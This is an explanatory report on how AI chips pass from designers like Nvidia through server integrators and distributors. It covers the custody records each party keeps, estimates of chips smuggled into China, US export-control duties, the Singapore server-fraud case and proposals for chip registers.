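# Who answers for AI chips after sale: chip designers, server integrators and the gap in custody records

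## How an AI chip becomes a server, and who keeps which records

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic that training and running AI models requires. The best known are the graphics processing units, or GPUs, of the American company Nvidia. AI chips reach data centers inside servers, and several companies have usually owned a chip by the time it is running there. Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips, have other companies make them, and sell them. Server integrators such as Dell, Gigabyte and Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) build the chips into servers or racks and sell those. The servers then pass through distributors and other resellers to data center operators, and customers often rent them remotely.

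Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China, so where a chip goes after its first sale is now a legal matter as well as a logistical one. Diversion means moving hardware to a place or user other than the one declared and permitted. Detecting diversion requires custody visibility, which means knowing who holds the hardware, where it is and who uses it at a given moment. A company registered in Ireland can hold a server in Finland that a customer in Brazil uses, and a different firm may have the paperwork for each of these facts.

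### From the foundry to the rented machine

Nvidia owns no chip factories. Its *Annual Review* (2026), which includes its yearly filing to US regulators, names the main contractors. A foundry, either TSMC of Taiwan or Samsung, prints Nvidia's design onto silicon wafers. While the foundry holds the wafers, it keeps records by production lot and wafer, because there are no separate chips yet. A packaging plant then cuts up the wafers and mounts each processor next to memory from SK Hynix, Micron or Samsung. Each chip is then tested, and the result is normally the first record of that particular chip. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet put the finished chips on boards, and each board gets a serial number. All these firms work to Nvidia's order, and the goods on their premises generally belong to Nvidia or soon will, so Nvidia can ask them where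 a part is.

That ends with the first sale. The integrator now owns and holds the boards, and the record is an invoice with a packing list. Nvidia calls these buyers direct customers. Besides integrators, they include distributors, cloud companies and some AI developers. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, one direct customer brought in 22% of Nvidia's $216 billion in revenue and another brought in 14%. Indirect customers buy Nvidia's products through direct customers. They include enterprises, public bodies and neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power).

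Nvidia's accounts suggest that end customers become harder to identify at this second step. Nvidia sorts revenue by where the customer has its headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. It estimates that 76% of the data-center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia may have better information in its sales files, but it would have less need to estimate if it had a full list of end customers.

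The integrator adds everything else a server needs. One model from Giga Computing (2025), Gigabyte's server subsidiary, holds up to eight Nvidia GPUs, along with two Intel processors, 32 memory modules, networking cards and four power supplies, in a layout that follows an Nvidia reference design. During assembly, the integrator records which boards went into which case, and normally nobody else makes such a record.

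Some integrators leave the assembly to contract manufacturers, so the company holding the parts may not own them. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, has reported on two arrangements at Foxconn, "buy and sell" and "consign". "Buy and sell" usually means that the manufacturer buys the expensive parts and resells them inside the finished machine. "Consign" usually means that the customer keeps title and the manufacturer only works on the parts, so a factory using both arrangements can hold identical boards that belong to different companies.

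A distributor buys the finished servers, still boxed, and resells them. While it owns them, it keeps them in a warehouse or has a freight company do so, and it records case numbers, an invoice and a delivery address. The integrator may have asked it to name the end user, the organization that will operate or use the hardware. The servers may then pass through more resellers. In a May 2026 statement about a diversion case in Taiwan, Supermicro described products resold through several parties "beyond direct manufacturer control". The company had an interest in describing them that way, but the phrase is a fair description of the paperwork.

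The data-center operator unpacks the servers, bolts them into racks and records each one's hall, rack and slot in an asset register. If the operator rents them out, the customer gets an account but never owns or holds any hardware. The only records of the rental are a contract, a bill and some logs. The customer may also rent the capacity to somebody else.

Who can answer the three custody questions depends on the stage. Until the first sale, the designer knows who holds a chip and where it is, and nobody is using it yet. Once the integrator has the chip, the designer knows only the buyer and the shipping address. After the next sale, the distributor has the current information, and the integrator knows only its buyer and where it sent the server. When the servers are running, the operator knows who holds them and where they are. It is also the only company in the chain with direct evidence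 of who uses them, though that evidence identifies only the account holder. Each seller's information covers only the next buyer and is accurate as of the day of delivery. US export law at first worked in much the same way, with each seller answering for its own sale.

### The numbers on the hardware

To get beyond that one step, an investigator needs a number to follow, and a server carries several.

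The board serial number is the easiest identifier to find. Nvidia (2023), in a guide to locating it, shows a sticker with a bar code on the card's rear plate. The program nvidia-smi, which reports on the GPUs in a machine, also gives the number, and Nvidia's manual for the program describes it as globally unique and immutable. People often call it the chip's serial number, but it belongs to the board or module that holds the chip. The GPU has its own identifiers, including a UUID, which is a long code unique to that GPU, and a 64-bit "per device identifier". The UUID isn't printed on any label, so reading it requires a running machine, whereas someone in a warehouse can photograph board serial numbers.

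In the eight-GPU servers common in AI data centers, the GPUs sit on a shared baseboard that has its own serial number. The sample output in Nvidia's guide lists the baseboard and GPU separately. The integrator also puts a label on the server case, with a number in its own format, and uses it for warranty claims and repairs. The field for the case number in Nvidia's sample is blank.

Recent data-center GPUs also carry a cryptographic identity, which nobody can peel off. A secret sits in fuses inside the GPU, and a certificate identifies that one device as a genuine Nvidia product. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a security analysis of the system, explains how a remote check works:

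1. The GPU mixes its secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key.
2. The checker follows a chain of five certificates from the device up to Nvidia's root certificate, and asks an Nvidia server whether any of them has lost its validity.
3. The GPU signs a report on its own state with the derived key.
4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the measurements in the report with reference values from Nvidia.

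If everything matches, the checker knows that it is dealing with that particular GPU, running the expected firmware. Nvidia built the system to protect customers' data on machines that other people control, not to track custody. It still identifies a chip far better than a sticker does, but it doesn't show where the chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes the same criticism of hardware-fused identities. Nvidia's software for reporting a chip's location came only in December 2025.

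The identity exists before any sale. Nvidia (2026) describes signing authorities for the individual manufacturing facilities that make its switch trays, the units that connect GPUs to one another. Each is under an authority at Nvidia's headquarters. If its GPUs follow the same pattern, Nvidia has a record of every genuine device from the day the factory certified it.

The designer would therefore naturally keep the lists of board serials, GPU identifiers and certificates, while the integrator keeps the list of case numbers and the build record. The distributor's invoices normally show only case numbers, so a designer's list of chips and a distributor's list of servers share no identifier. Matching them requires the integrator's build record, which goes out of date whenever a technician swaps a failed board and nobody updates the file.

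Sometimes the machine itself can show which GPU is in which server. On some systems, nvidia-smi reports the serial number of the case and the slot within it, alongside the GPU's own numbers. Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers can also show GPU serial numbers through their remote-management controllers, although Nvidia cautions that some servers have no such controller and that some controllers can't list the numbers. Both methods require access to the machine, which the operator has, but a custody check is often meant to test the operator's own claims.

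### An invented order of 128 chips

In a hypothetical example, a designer sells 128 chips to an integrator, which builds 16 servers with eight chips each and sells them all to a distributor. The distributor sells ten servers (80 chips) to a data-center operator and six (48 chips) to a smaller reseller, which resells them to its own buyer. Nobody shares records beyond what each sale requires.

| Sale | What the designer learns | What the integrator learns | What the distributor learns |
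|---|---|---|---|
| Designer to integrator, 128 chips | 128 serial numbers, the integrator's name and delivery address | The same serial numbers and, after the build, which eight chips are in each case | Nothing yet |
| Integrator to distributor, 16 servers | Nothing new | The distributor's name and address for 16 case numbers, and any end user the distributor declared | 16 case numbers and the integrator's name |
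| Distributor to operator, 10 servers | Nothing new | Nothing new, unless the operator asks for a repair | The operator's name and address for 10 case numbers |
| Distributor to reseller, 6 servers | Nothing new | Nothing new | The reseller's name and address for 6 case numbers |
| Reseller to its own buyer, 6 servers | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |

Suppose one of the 48 chips turns up in a country where it should not be, and somebody photographs its serial number. The designer can match the number to the integrator. The integrator's build record shows which case the chip went into, and its invoice shows which distributor bought that case. The distributor finds the case in the batch of six and names the reseller. The trace therefore needs files from three companies before it reaches the reseller, who may be abroad and may not reply. If the integrator had kept no build record,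 the trace would have ended with the integrator, which may have sold thousands of similar servers that year.

Checking that chips have stayed put is harder than tracing one that hasn't. Suppose the designer wants to confirm that the operator still has its 80 chips. The designer has no list of which 80 they should be, and finding all ten server cases in the right racks doesn't show that the chips are still inside. An inspector has to read the 80 serial numbers and compare them with the integrator's build record, allowing for repairs. If technicians replaced three failed chips in the first year, three serial numbers won't match even if the operator is honest.

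Some of this may change if Nvidia takes over more of the building. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Preparing to Sell Full AI Server Systems in 2026* (2025) relayed an analyst's suggestion that Nvidia could supply partners with nearly complete systems, starting with its Vera Rubin generation of chips. Lee and Hsiao, in *Nvidia to centralize AI server assembly with select manufacturers*, cited supply-chain sources who expected Wistron, Quanta and Foxconn to do the assembly under tighter Nvidia control. Both reports date from November 2025 and concern plans. Such an arrangement could give Nvidia most of the build record, but not a record of who buys the servers afterward.

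### Chips that stay with their designer

Designers that run their own data centers avoid much of the problem. Nvidia lists Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Microsoft among the cloud companies that design chips for their own platforms. When Google installs a chip it designed in its own data center, contractors have manufactured the chip, but it hasn't been sold through an integrator or distributor. A single asset register can link the board's serial number to its rack position, so Google can say who holds the chip and where it is without asking another company. Knowing who uses the chip is harder, because cloud customers rent the machines and Google has to check who they are like any other operator. A designer that sells its chips, or places them in another company's data center, loses this advantage and faces the same questions as Nvidia.

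Some Nvidia chips take a similarly short route. Large cloud companies buy directly from Nvidia and finish the servers themselves or hire an integrator to do it, so the first buyer also operates the chips.

### How many chips reached China anyway

How much the gap in records matters depends on how much hardware is diverted because of it. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip from 2022, in 8-bit arithmetic. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

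There is no register of diverted chips, so Epoch AI estimates their number in two ways. The first estimate adds up public allegations of diverted or missing chips from indictments and press investigations. The total is about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power. In the first, US prosecutors accuse people connected with Super Micro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a pass-through company that redirected them to China. Epoch converts this to roughly 141,000 H100-equivalents. The second case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch counts the difference of 50,000 GPUs as 111,000 H100-equivalents.

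The Megaspeed entry comes from comparing two lists, and a difference between them does not prove smuggling. Epoch's model allows for this by using a range of zero to 50,000 for the number of chips that reached China. For the Super Micro case, it assumes between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. It then applies a general reduction for inaccurate reports (median accuracy 80%) and scales the result up for undetected diversion. Its central assumption is that a quarter of diverted chips are detected, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. Research on tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced this assumption.

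Most of the spread in the estimate comes from the assumed detection rate, which nobody has measured. In a rough calculation, taking the midpoints for the two big cases and leaving the rest unchanged gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Eighty percent of that is about 150,000, so a detection rate of 25% implies a total of around 610,000. A rate of 10% implies 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% implies 190,000. Epoch's own simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many times, has a median of 530,000 on this side and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

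The other side of the estimate starts with China's gray market, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 for 2024, and 20 to 200 for 2025) by the number of chips each sells per year (usually 204 to 12,000). It raises the upper limit on chips per seller for April to July 2025, when Washington had also restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier rules. It then adds an allowance for chips that buyers bring in without a middleman. The resulting median is 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

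Much of this second model follows work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025). Its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They described the data as patchy and likely unreliable.

Epoch's headline range is a weighted average of the estimates from the two sides, and it is narrower than either. The narrower range would be justified if the two estimates were independent, but they draw on some of the same press reports, and Epoch thinks some of the same chips probably appear in both. The agreement with other estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because those estimates aren't fully independent either. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch, using part of the CNAS method, estimated 169,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk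 started from the CNAS figure to reach its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

Customs records offer a check that doesn't rely on vendor counts or detection rates. A September 2026 comparison on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that one route. At the prices in the Super Micro case, $3 billion would buy roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents. Customs statistics can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the gap supports little more than the order of magnitude.

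Epoch's estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China. It leaves out chips in data centers elsewhere that Chinese customers use over the internet, a practice US rules generally allowed when Epoch published the estimate in April 2026. The paperwork for those chips may give their location correctly, but the evidence of who uses them is in the data center operators' customer accounts.

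## 2022 to early 2025: each seller answers for its own sale

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began requiring a license to send the most capable AI chips to China. It added two entries to the Commerce Control List, which lists goods that may need a license and gives each entry a code called an ECCN. Entry 3A090 covers the chips, and 4A090 covers computers, circuit assemblies and components that contain them. Without 4A090, an integrator could have avoided the chip controls by building the chips into servers.

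The 2022 version of 3A090 covered only chips that met two tests. A chip's processing performance, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, had to be at least 4,800, and its links to other chips had to run at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a score of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area. It kept 4,800 as the main threshold, well below the H100's score of nearly 16,000.

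The 2023 revision also extended the license requirement to some forty more countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the hardware was going. Singapore and Malaysia weren't among the forty. For more than a year, an integrator could generally send H100 servers to a Malaysian company in Malaysia without a license, but needed one if the customer was a subsidiary of a Chinese company. A sale's legality could therefore depend on whom the buyer named as the end user.

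### Who counts as the exporter

*Part 772* of BIS's Export Administration Regulations defines an "exporter" as a person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control a shipment out of the country. When Nvidia sells boards to an integrator in California, it makes a domestic sale. The integrator becomes the exporter when it ships the finished server abroad. It then has to classify the server, look up the destination and identify the end user.

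Many boards never enter the United States. Nvidia's contractors make them in Asia, and a Taiwanese integrator such as Gigabyte can build them into servers in Taiwan. Nobody in that chain fits the definition of an exporter, but US rules still apply. BIS's *Part 736* lists ten general prohibitions, several of which cover re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Prohibition Two covers foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled US content. Prohibition Three covers certain foreign goods that are the "direct product" of US technology or software, and is usually the one that applies to a chip made in Taiwan. If a Singaporean company buys such a server and sends it on to Malaysia, US law holds that company responsible for the second shipment. Enforcing this is harder, because the company may have no staff or assets in the United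 States.

Five kinds of fact determine what a company must do: what the item is, where it is going, who will use it, what they will use it for, and what else the company is doing to support the deal, such as financing it. BIS lists these under the heading "Facts about your transaction" in the introductory part of the regulations. A later resale is a new transaction with a new responsible party, and the regulations don't generally require that party to tell the original seller about the resale.

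### What a seller has to know

Some of the prohibitions apply whatever the company believed. Prohibition One, for example, forbids shipping a listed item without a license to a country for which one is required, so a company that sends H100s straight to Shanghai can't use ignorance as a defense. Knowledge matters when the route is indirect, because Prohibition Five forbids "knowingly" supplying banned end users or end uses, and Prohibition Ten forbids dealing in an item with knowledge of a violation.

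BIS defines knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts or its willful avoidance of them. An integrator therefore has knowledge in the legal sense if it strongly suspects its buyer will forward servers to China and deliberately avoids asking.

An integrator that was merely careless is less exposed to liability. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to its definition of "knowledge" and replacing the phrase "high probability", which would have brought the test closer to what a company should have realized. The old wording was still in force in August 2026. BIS also seems to have been slow to use the full definition. NYU's *From peanuts to elephant sized penalties* (2025) describes a settlement based on awareness of a high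 probability as well as actual knowledge, and treats this as an escalation.

BIS publishes "Know Your Customer" guidance to help sellers apply the definition. The guidance lists red flags, which are signs in a transaction that oblige the seller to inquire before shipping. They include a customer with little business background, an offer to pay cash for something very expensive, a delivery addressed to a freight forwarder and an abnormal shipping route. Another example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers.

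If there are no red flags, the seller can generally take the buyer's word, with "no affirmative duty" to verify it or "go behind" it. If there is a red flag, the seller has to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, and then reconsider everything it knows. A seller that still has doubts must either drop the deal or give BIS the facts, for example in a license application. Under the guidance, what an employee knows may also count as known to the firm. A designer whose engineers help an indirect customer set up its machines may therefore be legally treated as knowing more than its sales records show.

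BIS did not add the red flag that best fits AI servers until December 2024. It warns about orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, such as an order from a distributor that would never use the equipment itself, and it lists advanced computing items among the goods whose sellers would typically know the end user. Since then, an integrator with an order from a distributor has had to resolve who will own or use the servers before shipping them. Earlier, it could have concluded from the general guidance that it had to do this, but it had more room to argue otherwise.

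### After the sale

General Prohibition Ten is the rule most likely to apply to a designer long after it has sold a chip. Under BIS's text, nobody may sell, transfer, finance, store, transport or service an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended in connection with it. No license exception applies. If Nvidia learned that a board had entered China illegally, it could not repair the board, even if it had originally made a lawful sale to a company in California. BIS lists a service request for an item with a doubtful license history as a red flag.

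The rule doesn't oblige Nvidia to find out where the board is, and it gives any seller a reason not to. A seller can go on supplying and supporting a customer while unaware of a diversion, but if it discovers one, it may have to stop and may also have to explain when it first suspected something. BIS tries to remove this incentive by warning companies not to "self-blind" by, for example, telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing the real destination. But the warning concerns information that reaches a firm "in the normal course of business", and a designer that never set up a way to follow its chips hasn't cut off any such information.

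The record-keeping duty has a similar limit. BIS's *§ 762.2 Records to be retained* covers papers that a sale normally produces, including contracts, correspondence, notes, invitations to bid and books of account. Under BIS's *§ 762.6 Period of retention*, companies must keep them for five years from the latest of several events, including the export and any "known" re-export, transfer or diversion. A diversion the seller never hears about doesn't restart the five years. An integrator that exported a server in March 2023 may be free to destroy the file in March 2028, even if the server is still running elsewhere.

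These rules can be applied to the invented order of 128 chips in the previous section, assuming that the designer and the integrator are both in California and the distributor is in Singapore.

1. The designer looks into the integrator, finds an established manufacturer and no red flags, and files the contract and invoice.
2. The integrator, as exporter, classifies its 16 servers under 4A090 and confirms that Singapore needs no license. The distributor names a local data-center operator as end user, nothing looks odd, and the integrator ships.
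3. The distributor sends ten servers to the operator and six to a smaller reseller.
4. The reseller sends its six servers to China without a license.

The reseller has broken US law. The distributor has too, if it knew what the reseller would do or was aware of a high probability of it. The integrator is probably not liable if it had no reason to doubt the distributor's statement. The designer has complied in full, and its last record of the 48 missing chips is a delivery address in California.

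### What the contracts added

Sellers could ask for more by contract than the regulations required. On custody, they could ask a buyer to name the end user, promise not to resell, impose the same terms on its own customers, let the seller inspect the hardware, or accept that a breach would end its warranty or support.

The companies described such terms only broadly in public. In December 2024 Dell said that it required distributors and resellers to follow export controls and would end its relationship with those that didn't, according to Znews, a Vietnamese news site. Malay Mail's *Singapore reaffirms compliance with US export laws amid DeepSeek-Nvidia chip diversion concerns* (2025) quoted an Nvidia spokesman as saying that the company insisted that its partners obey the law and would "act accordingly" if it heard otherwise.

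More specific wording has come out in a criminal case in Singapore. According to techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, the charge sheets accuse buyers of falsely promising that servers would go only to the "authorised ultimate consignee of end users". This promise combines an end-user statement with a ban on resale.

How well these terms work depends on whether the buyer is still around. A distributor with a warehouse, staff and orders for next year can lose a great deal by breaking its contract, but a company set up to make a few purchases can stop responding to the seller.

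| Term | What the buyer agrees to | What the seller can still do if the buyer vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| End-user statement | To name the organization that will operate the hardware | Report a false statement to the police, and show regulators what it relied on |
| Resale ban | To keep the hardware, or to ask before passing it on | Sue a company that may have no assets |
| Terms passed down to distributors | To impose the same conditions on its own customers | Act against the distributor above the missing buyer, if that distributor failed to impose them |
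| Audit right | To open its premises and records | Visit the declared address and establish that the hardware isn't there |
| Loss of warranty or support | To lose coverage after a breach | Refuse service if the serial number comes up again |

None of these brings the hardware back. A resale ban normally binds only the company that agreed to it, so the next buyer of the servers has broken no promise to the integrator. Nvidia can enforce its terms against an integrator, and the integrator can enforce its own against a distributor, but Nvidia generally has no contract with the distributor's customer.

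Nvidia has commercial leverage over integrators. While its chips were scarce, an integrator that lost its allocation would quickly have lost sales. Integrators could put similar pressure on distributors. This pressure weakens with each resale and has little effect on a buyer that wants only one delivery.

Of the five terms, only the warranty can help trace hardware after its first dishonest owner passes it on, because a repair request usually includes a serial number. This works only if the new owner asks for help. BIS treats a customer's refusal of routine installation, training or maintenance as a red flag, presumably because a buyer with something to hide wants to avoid visits from the supplier.

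### The spot checks of 2024

In April 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained advanced Nvidia chips inside servers from Dell, Super Micro and Gigabyte. Lok recalled the finding a year later in *Servers used in Singapore fraud case may contain Nvidia chips, minister says*. The servers came from three integrators, so a lapse at one of them couldn't explain every case. But a server's presence in a Chinese laboratory shows only where it ended up. It could have entered China before the rules covered it, or later through several resellers.

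Later that year the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to look into how its products had reached China, according to a report by the technology news outlet The Information that Znews relayed. Nvidia in turn asked Super Micro and Dell to make random checks on customers in Southeast Asia. Gao and Hawkins (2025) wrote in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* that the checks were meant to verify that the customers still had the servers they had bought.

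Commerce took its request to Nvidia, the chip designer, although the server integrators had made the sales in question. Nvidia was a sensible place to start because its chips were in all the servers, but it didn't have the contracts or customer records needed to do the checks itself. It therefore passed the request to the integrators, which had those records.

The checks had mixed results at best. Five parties involved in smuggling told The Information that they had tried to evade recent Super Micro inspections. A person close to Super Micro said that some customers had copied the serial numbers of servers with Nvidia chips and attached them to other equipment. In some cases, people had also changed the serial number that the server's software reported. All these accounts are anonymous, and smugglers may exaggerate their skill. The account from the person close to Super Micro is more convincing,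 because the company had little to gain from suggesting that customers could fool its inspectors.

Random sampling was probably not the main weakness. If a buyer has secretly moved six of its 16 servers, an inspector who picks four at random has an 88% chance of choosing at least one that is missing. An inspector who picks two has a 63% chance. These figures assume that the inspector can recognize a missing server. If another machine with the right label is in its place, even a check of all 16 can find nothing wrong.

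Inspectors working from an integrator's sales records would naturally have looked for case numbers. The cryptographic identity inside a recent Nvidia GPU would have been much harder to copy than a case number, but checking it would have required working machines, records from both Nvidia and the integrator, and the buyer's cooperation.

In response to the report, Nvidia said it required customers and partners to comply strictly with export restrictions. Super Micro told Reuters it met all US requirements on its GPU sales and would investigate and act against unauthorized exports. Both statements could be true even if the hardware was missing, because a seller could meet its obligations without knowing where the servers were.

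### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore brought the first large criminal case over end-user statements for AI servers. On February 26, 2025, police raided 22 locations, and the next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud. According to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*, the investigation began with an anonymous tip, and the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, denied that the United States had asked for it.

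The alleged victims are the server suppliers. The main accusation, set out in Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), is that three senior officers of the Aperia Group, which consists of three Singaporean companies, lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. They allegedly told the suppliers, falsely, that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers it was buying. Lying to a supplier in this way can be a crime in Singapore whether or not the servers' later movements broke US law. Singapore prosecutes fraud but doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026).

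The end-user statement thus helped prosecutors more than it would have helped a supplier trying to recover its servers. Under the BIS guidance, an integrator may also rely on its buyer's declarations if there are no red flags, so Dell or Super Micro could use the statement at the center of the charges against Aperia as a defense in the United States.

Police accuse the controller of a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life, of deceiving Super Micro twice in November 2023. He allegedly claimed that he was an employee of the company and that it would hold the servers and lease them to others. Even if that had been true, Super Micro would still have needed the lessees' names to know who would be using the servers.

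In March 2025 the prosecution put the purchases at around US$250 million for two of the Aperia officers and US$140 million for the controller of Luxuriate Your Life, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Up to 1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*. The fraud charges don't settle whether the suppliers should have been suspicious. BIS lists a customer with little or no business background as a red flag, so the answer would depend on what each supplier knew about its buyer and what it asked. The police statements describe what the buyers allegedly said, but not how the suppliers checked it. They also don't mention any supplier visiting Aperia, though the alleged deception continued for about two months after the reports of spot checks in Southeast Asia.

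Singapore soon ran into the same problem as the companies. Its investigators found that servers from Dell and Super Micro had gone to Malaysia. Shanmugam thought they might contain Nvidia chips but didn't know whether they had stayed there. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he told reporters. Singapore asked Malaysia where the servers had gone, and asked the United States for information and documents related to the suppliers.

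In April 2026 prosecutors also charged Aperia's chief financial officer, whom the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) describes as part of the alleged conspiracy against Dell. In July they charged the three Aperia firms and Luxuriate Your Life, the first companies charged in the case.

In November 2026, prosecutors charged two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, over a second sale of some of the hardware. The companies allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors say they had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. A man who was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global was also charged. The charges came about 20 months after the first arrests, and they don't establish where the servers are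 now.

Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which draws on local reports, values the 917 servers at just over US$100 million. That comes to about $110,000 each, well below the usual price of a server with eight H100s at the time. The contents of any one server can't be determined from the average, and the authorities don't claim that every server contained Nvidia chips.

Prosecutors have now charged five people and six companies, and the newest defendants are due back in court on January 4, 2027. Aperia's former chief executive has pleaded not guilty to all 11 charges, and the group denies the allegations, according to wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case*. The lawyer for the man charged in November said his client was cooperating with investigators. Dell, Super Micro and Asus aren't defendants.

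Accounts differ on how much the suppliers have helped. In November 2026 Singapore's home affairs ministry said that Super Micro had given only "limited cooperation" to its wider investigation of server purchases, and that repeated requests to US authorities since September 2025 had produced little information about the company. Super Micro replied that it had engaged with every request from Singapore. The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?* reports both positions. If the ministry is right, even police investigating a fraud against a supplier may struggle to get the supplier's records.

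### Billed to Singapore, delivered elsewhere

Nvidia's accounts had already drawn attention to Singapore, because customers there received 22% of its billings in one quarter of 2024, making Singapore its largest market after the United States. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful AI model, and US officials began to examine whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. Some observers saw the 22% as a sign that it had.

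In the statement Malay Mail quoted, Nvidia explained that the figure reflected "bill to" locations rather than "ship to" locations, and that many customers used Singaporean entities to buy products destined for the United States and other Western countries. In February 2025 a Singaporean minister told Parliament that products Nvidia had sold to Singapore and physically delivered there made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. The rest of the sales billed to Singapore involved no shipment into the country, according to The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*.

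Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* puts Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue at 18% for the full fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Nvidia took in about $130 billion that year, so it billed some $23 billion to Singapore, while deliveries at the minister's rate would have come to less than $1.3 billion. The explanation shows that far less than a fifth of Nvidia's output passed through Singapore. It doesn't rule out diversion on the scale prosecutors allege, since the $390 million in the fraud case is less than a third of $1.3 billion.

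The servers in the fraud case may not be counted in either figure, because both figures cover Nvidia's own sales and Aperia bought from integrators. The Dell entity that Aperia's officers allegedly deceived was a Singaporean branch, but Nvidia would have billed whichever Dell company bought the chips. If that company was in the United States, Nvidia would have recorded an American sale before Aperia placed its order.

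Nvidia's accounts for fiscal 2026 instead group revenue by where customers have their headquarters, and the United States, Taiwan and China together made up 98% of it. Singapore's large share no longer appears in the main figures. A chip that Nvidia sells to Dell or Super Micro now counts as a sale to the United States, even if the finished server goes to Singapore and then to Malaysia.

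## January 2025 to January 2026: rules and proposals for reporting, registers and audits

Singapore had to ask Malaysia where the servers had gone because nobody kept a list of which company held which chip. Researchers had proposed such a list, called a chip register or registry, in 2023, shortly before the first purchases in the Singapore case, but nobody had built one by January 2025. That month, the US government began a year of narrower experiments with reporting and outside checks.

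### The 2023 proposals for a register

The register began as part of an arms control plan in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed a way for governments to check each other's compliance with future agreements on training AI models. Inspectors would examine a sample of each company's chips. The sample would be of little use if the company had hidden other chips, so the plan needed a directory of every chip's owner.

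The directory would start at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at the 14-nanometer level or below, so monitors could count their output. The wafers, and later the chips, would move along a chain of custody, and if any went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. When a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its unique ID to that owner. Somebody would have to update the entry whenever the chip changed hands or broke.

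Shavit's rule holds the last owner of a chip responsible for it, so a company that can't present a chip has to explain why. This is a big change from the export rules, under which a seller that saw no red flags has usually done its duty once it ships.

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald adapted the idea to export controls in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). They pointed out that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be. They proposed that exporters supply the first entries as a condition of a license that BIS would normally grant. After that, a report would be due whenever someone resold, destroyed or lost a chip. BIS already required reports after shipment for some high-performance computers.

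In the hypothetical order, the integrator would register all 128 chips to the distributor, which would then transfer 80 to the data-center operator and 48 to the smaller reseller. If the reseller sent its 48 chips to China and reported nothing, the register would still list them under the reseller's name. An investigator with a photo of a chip's serial number could go straight to the reseller instead of collecting files from three companies.

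Dishonest owners won't report their own diversions, so the proposal depends on inspections. Every two weeks BIS would pick chip IDs at random and tell the owners to mail those chips to a nearby US commercial office. The deadline would be too short for an owner to bring a chip back from China or Russia. Staff would scan the ID, look for tampering, check where the package came from and return the chip within a day or two. If a chip didn't arrive, BIS could visit the owner, investigate earlier owners or issue an order temporarily barring the owner from buying more.

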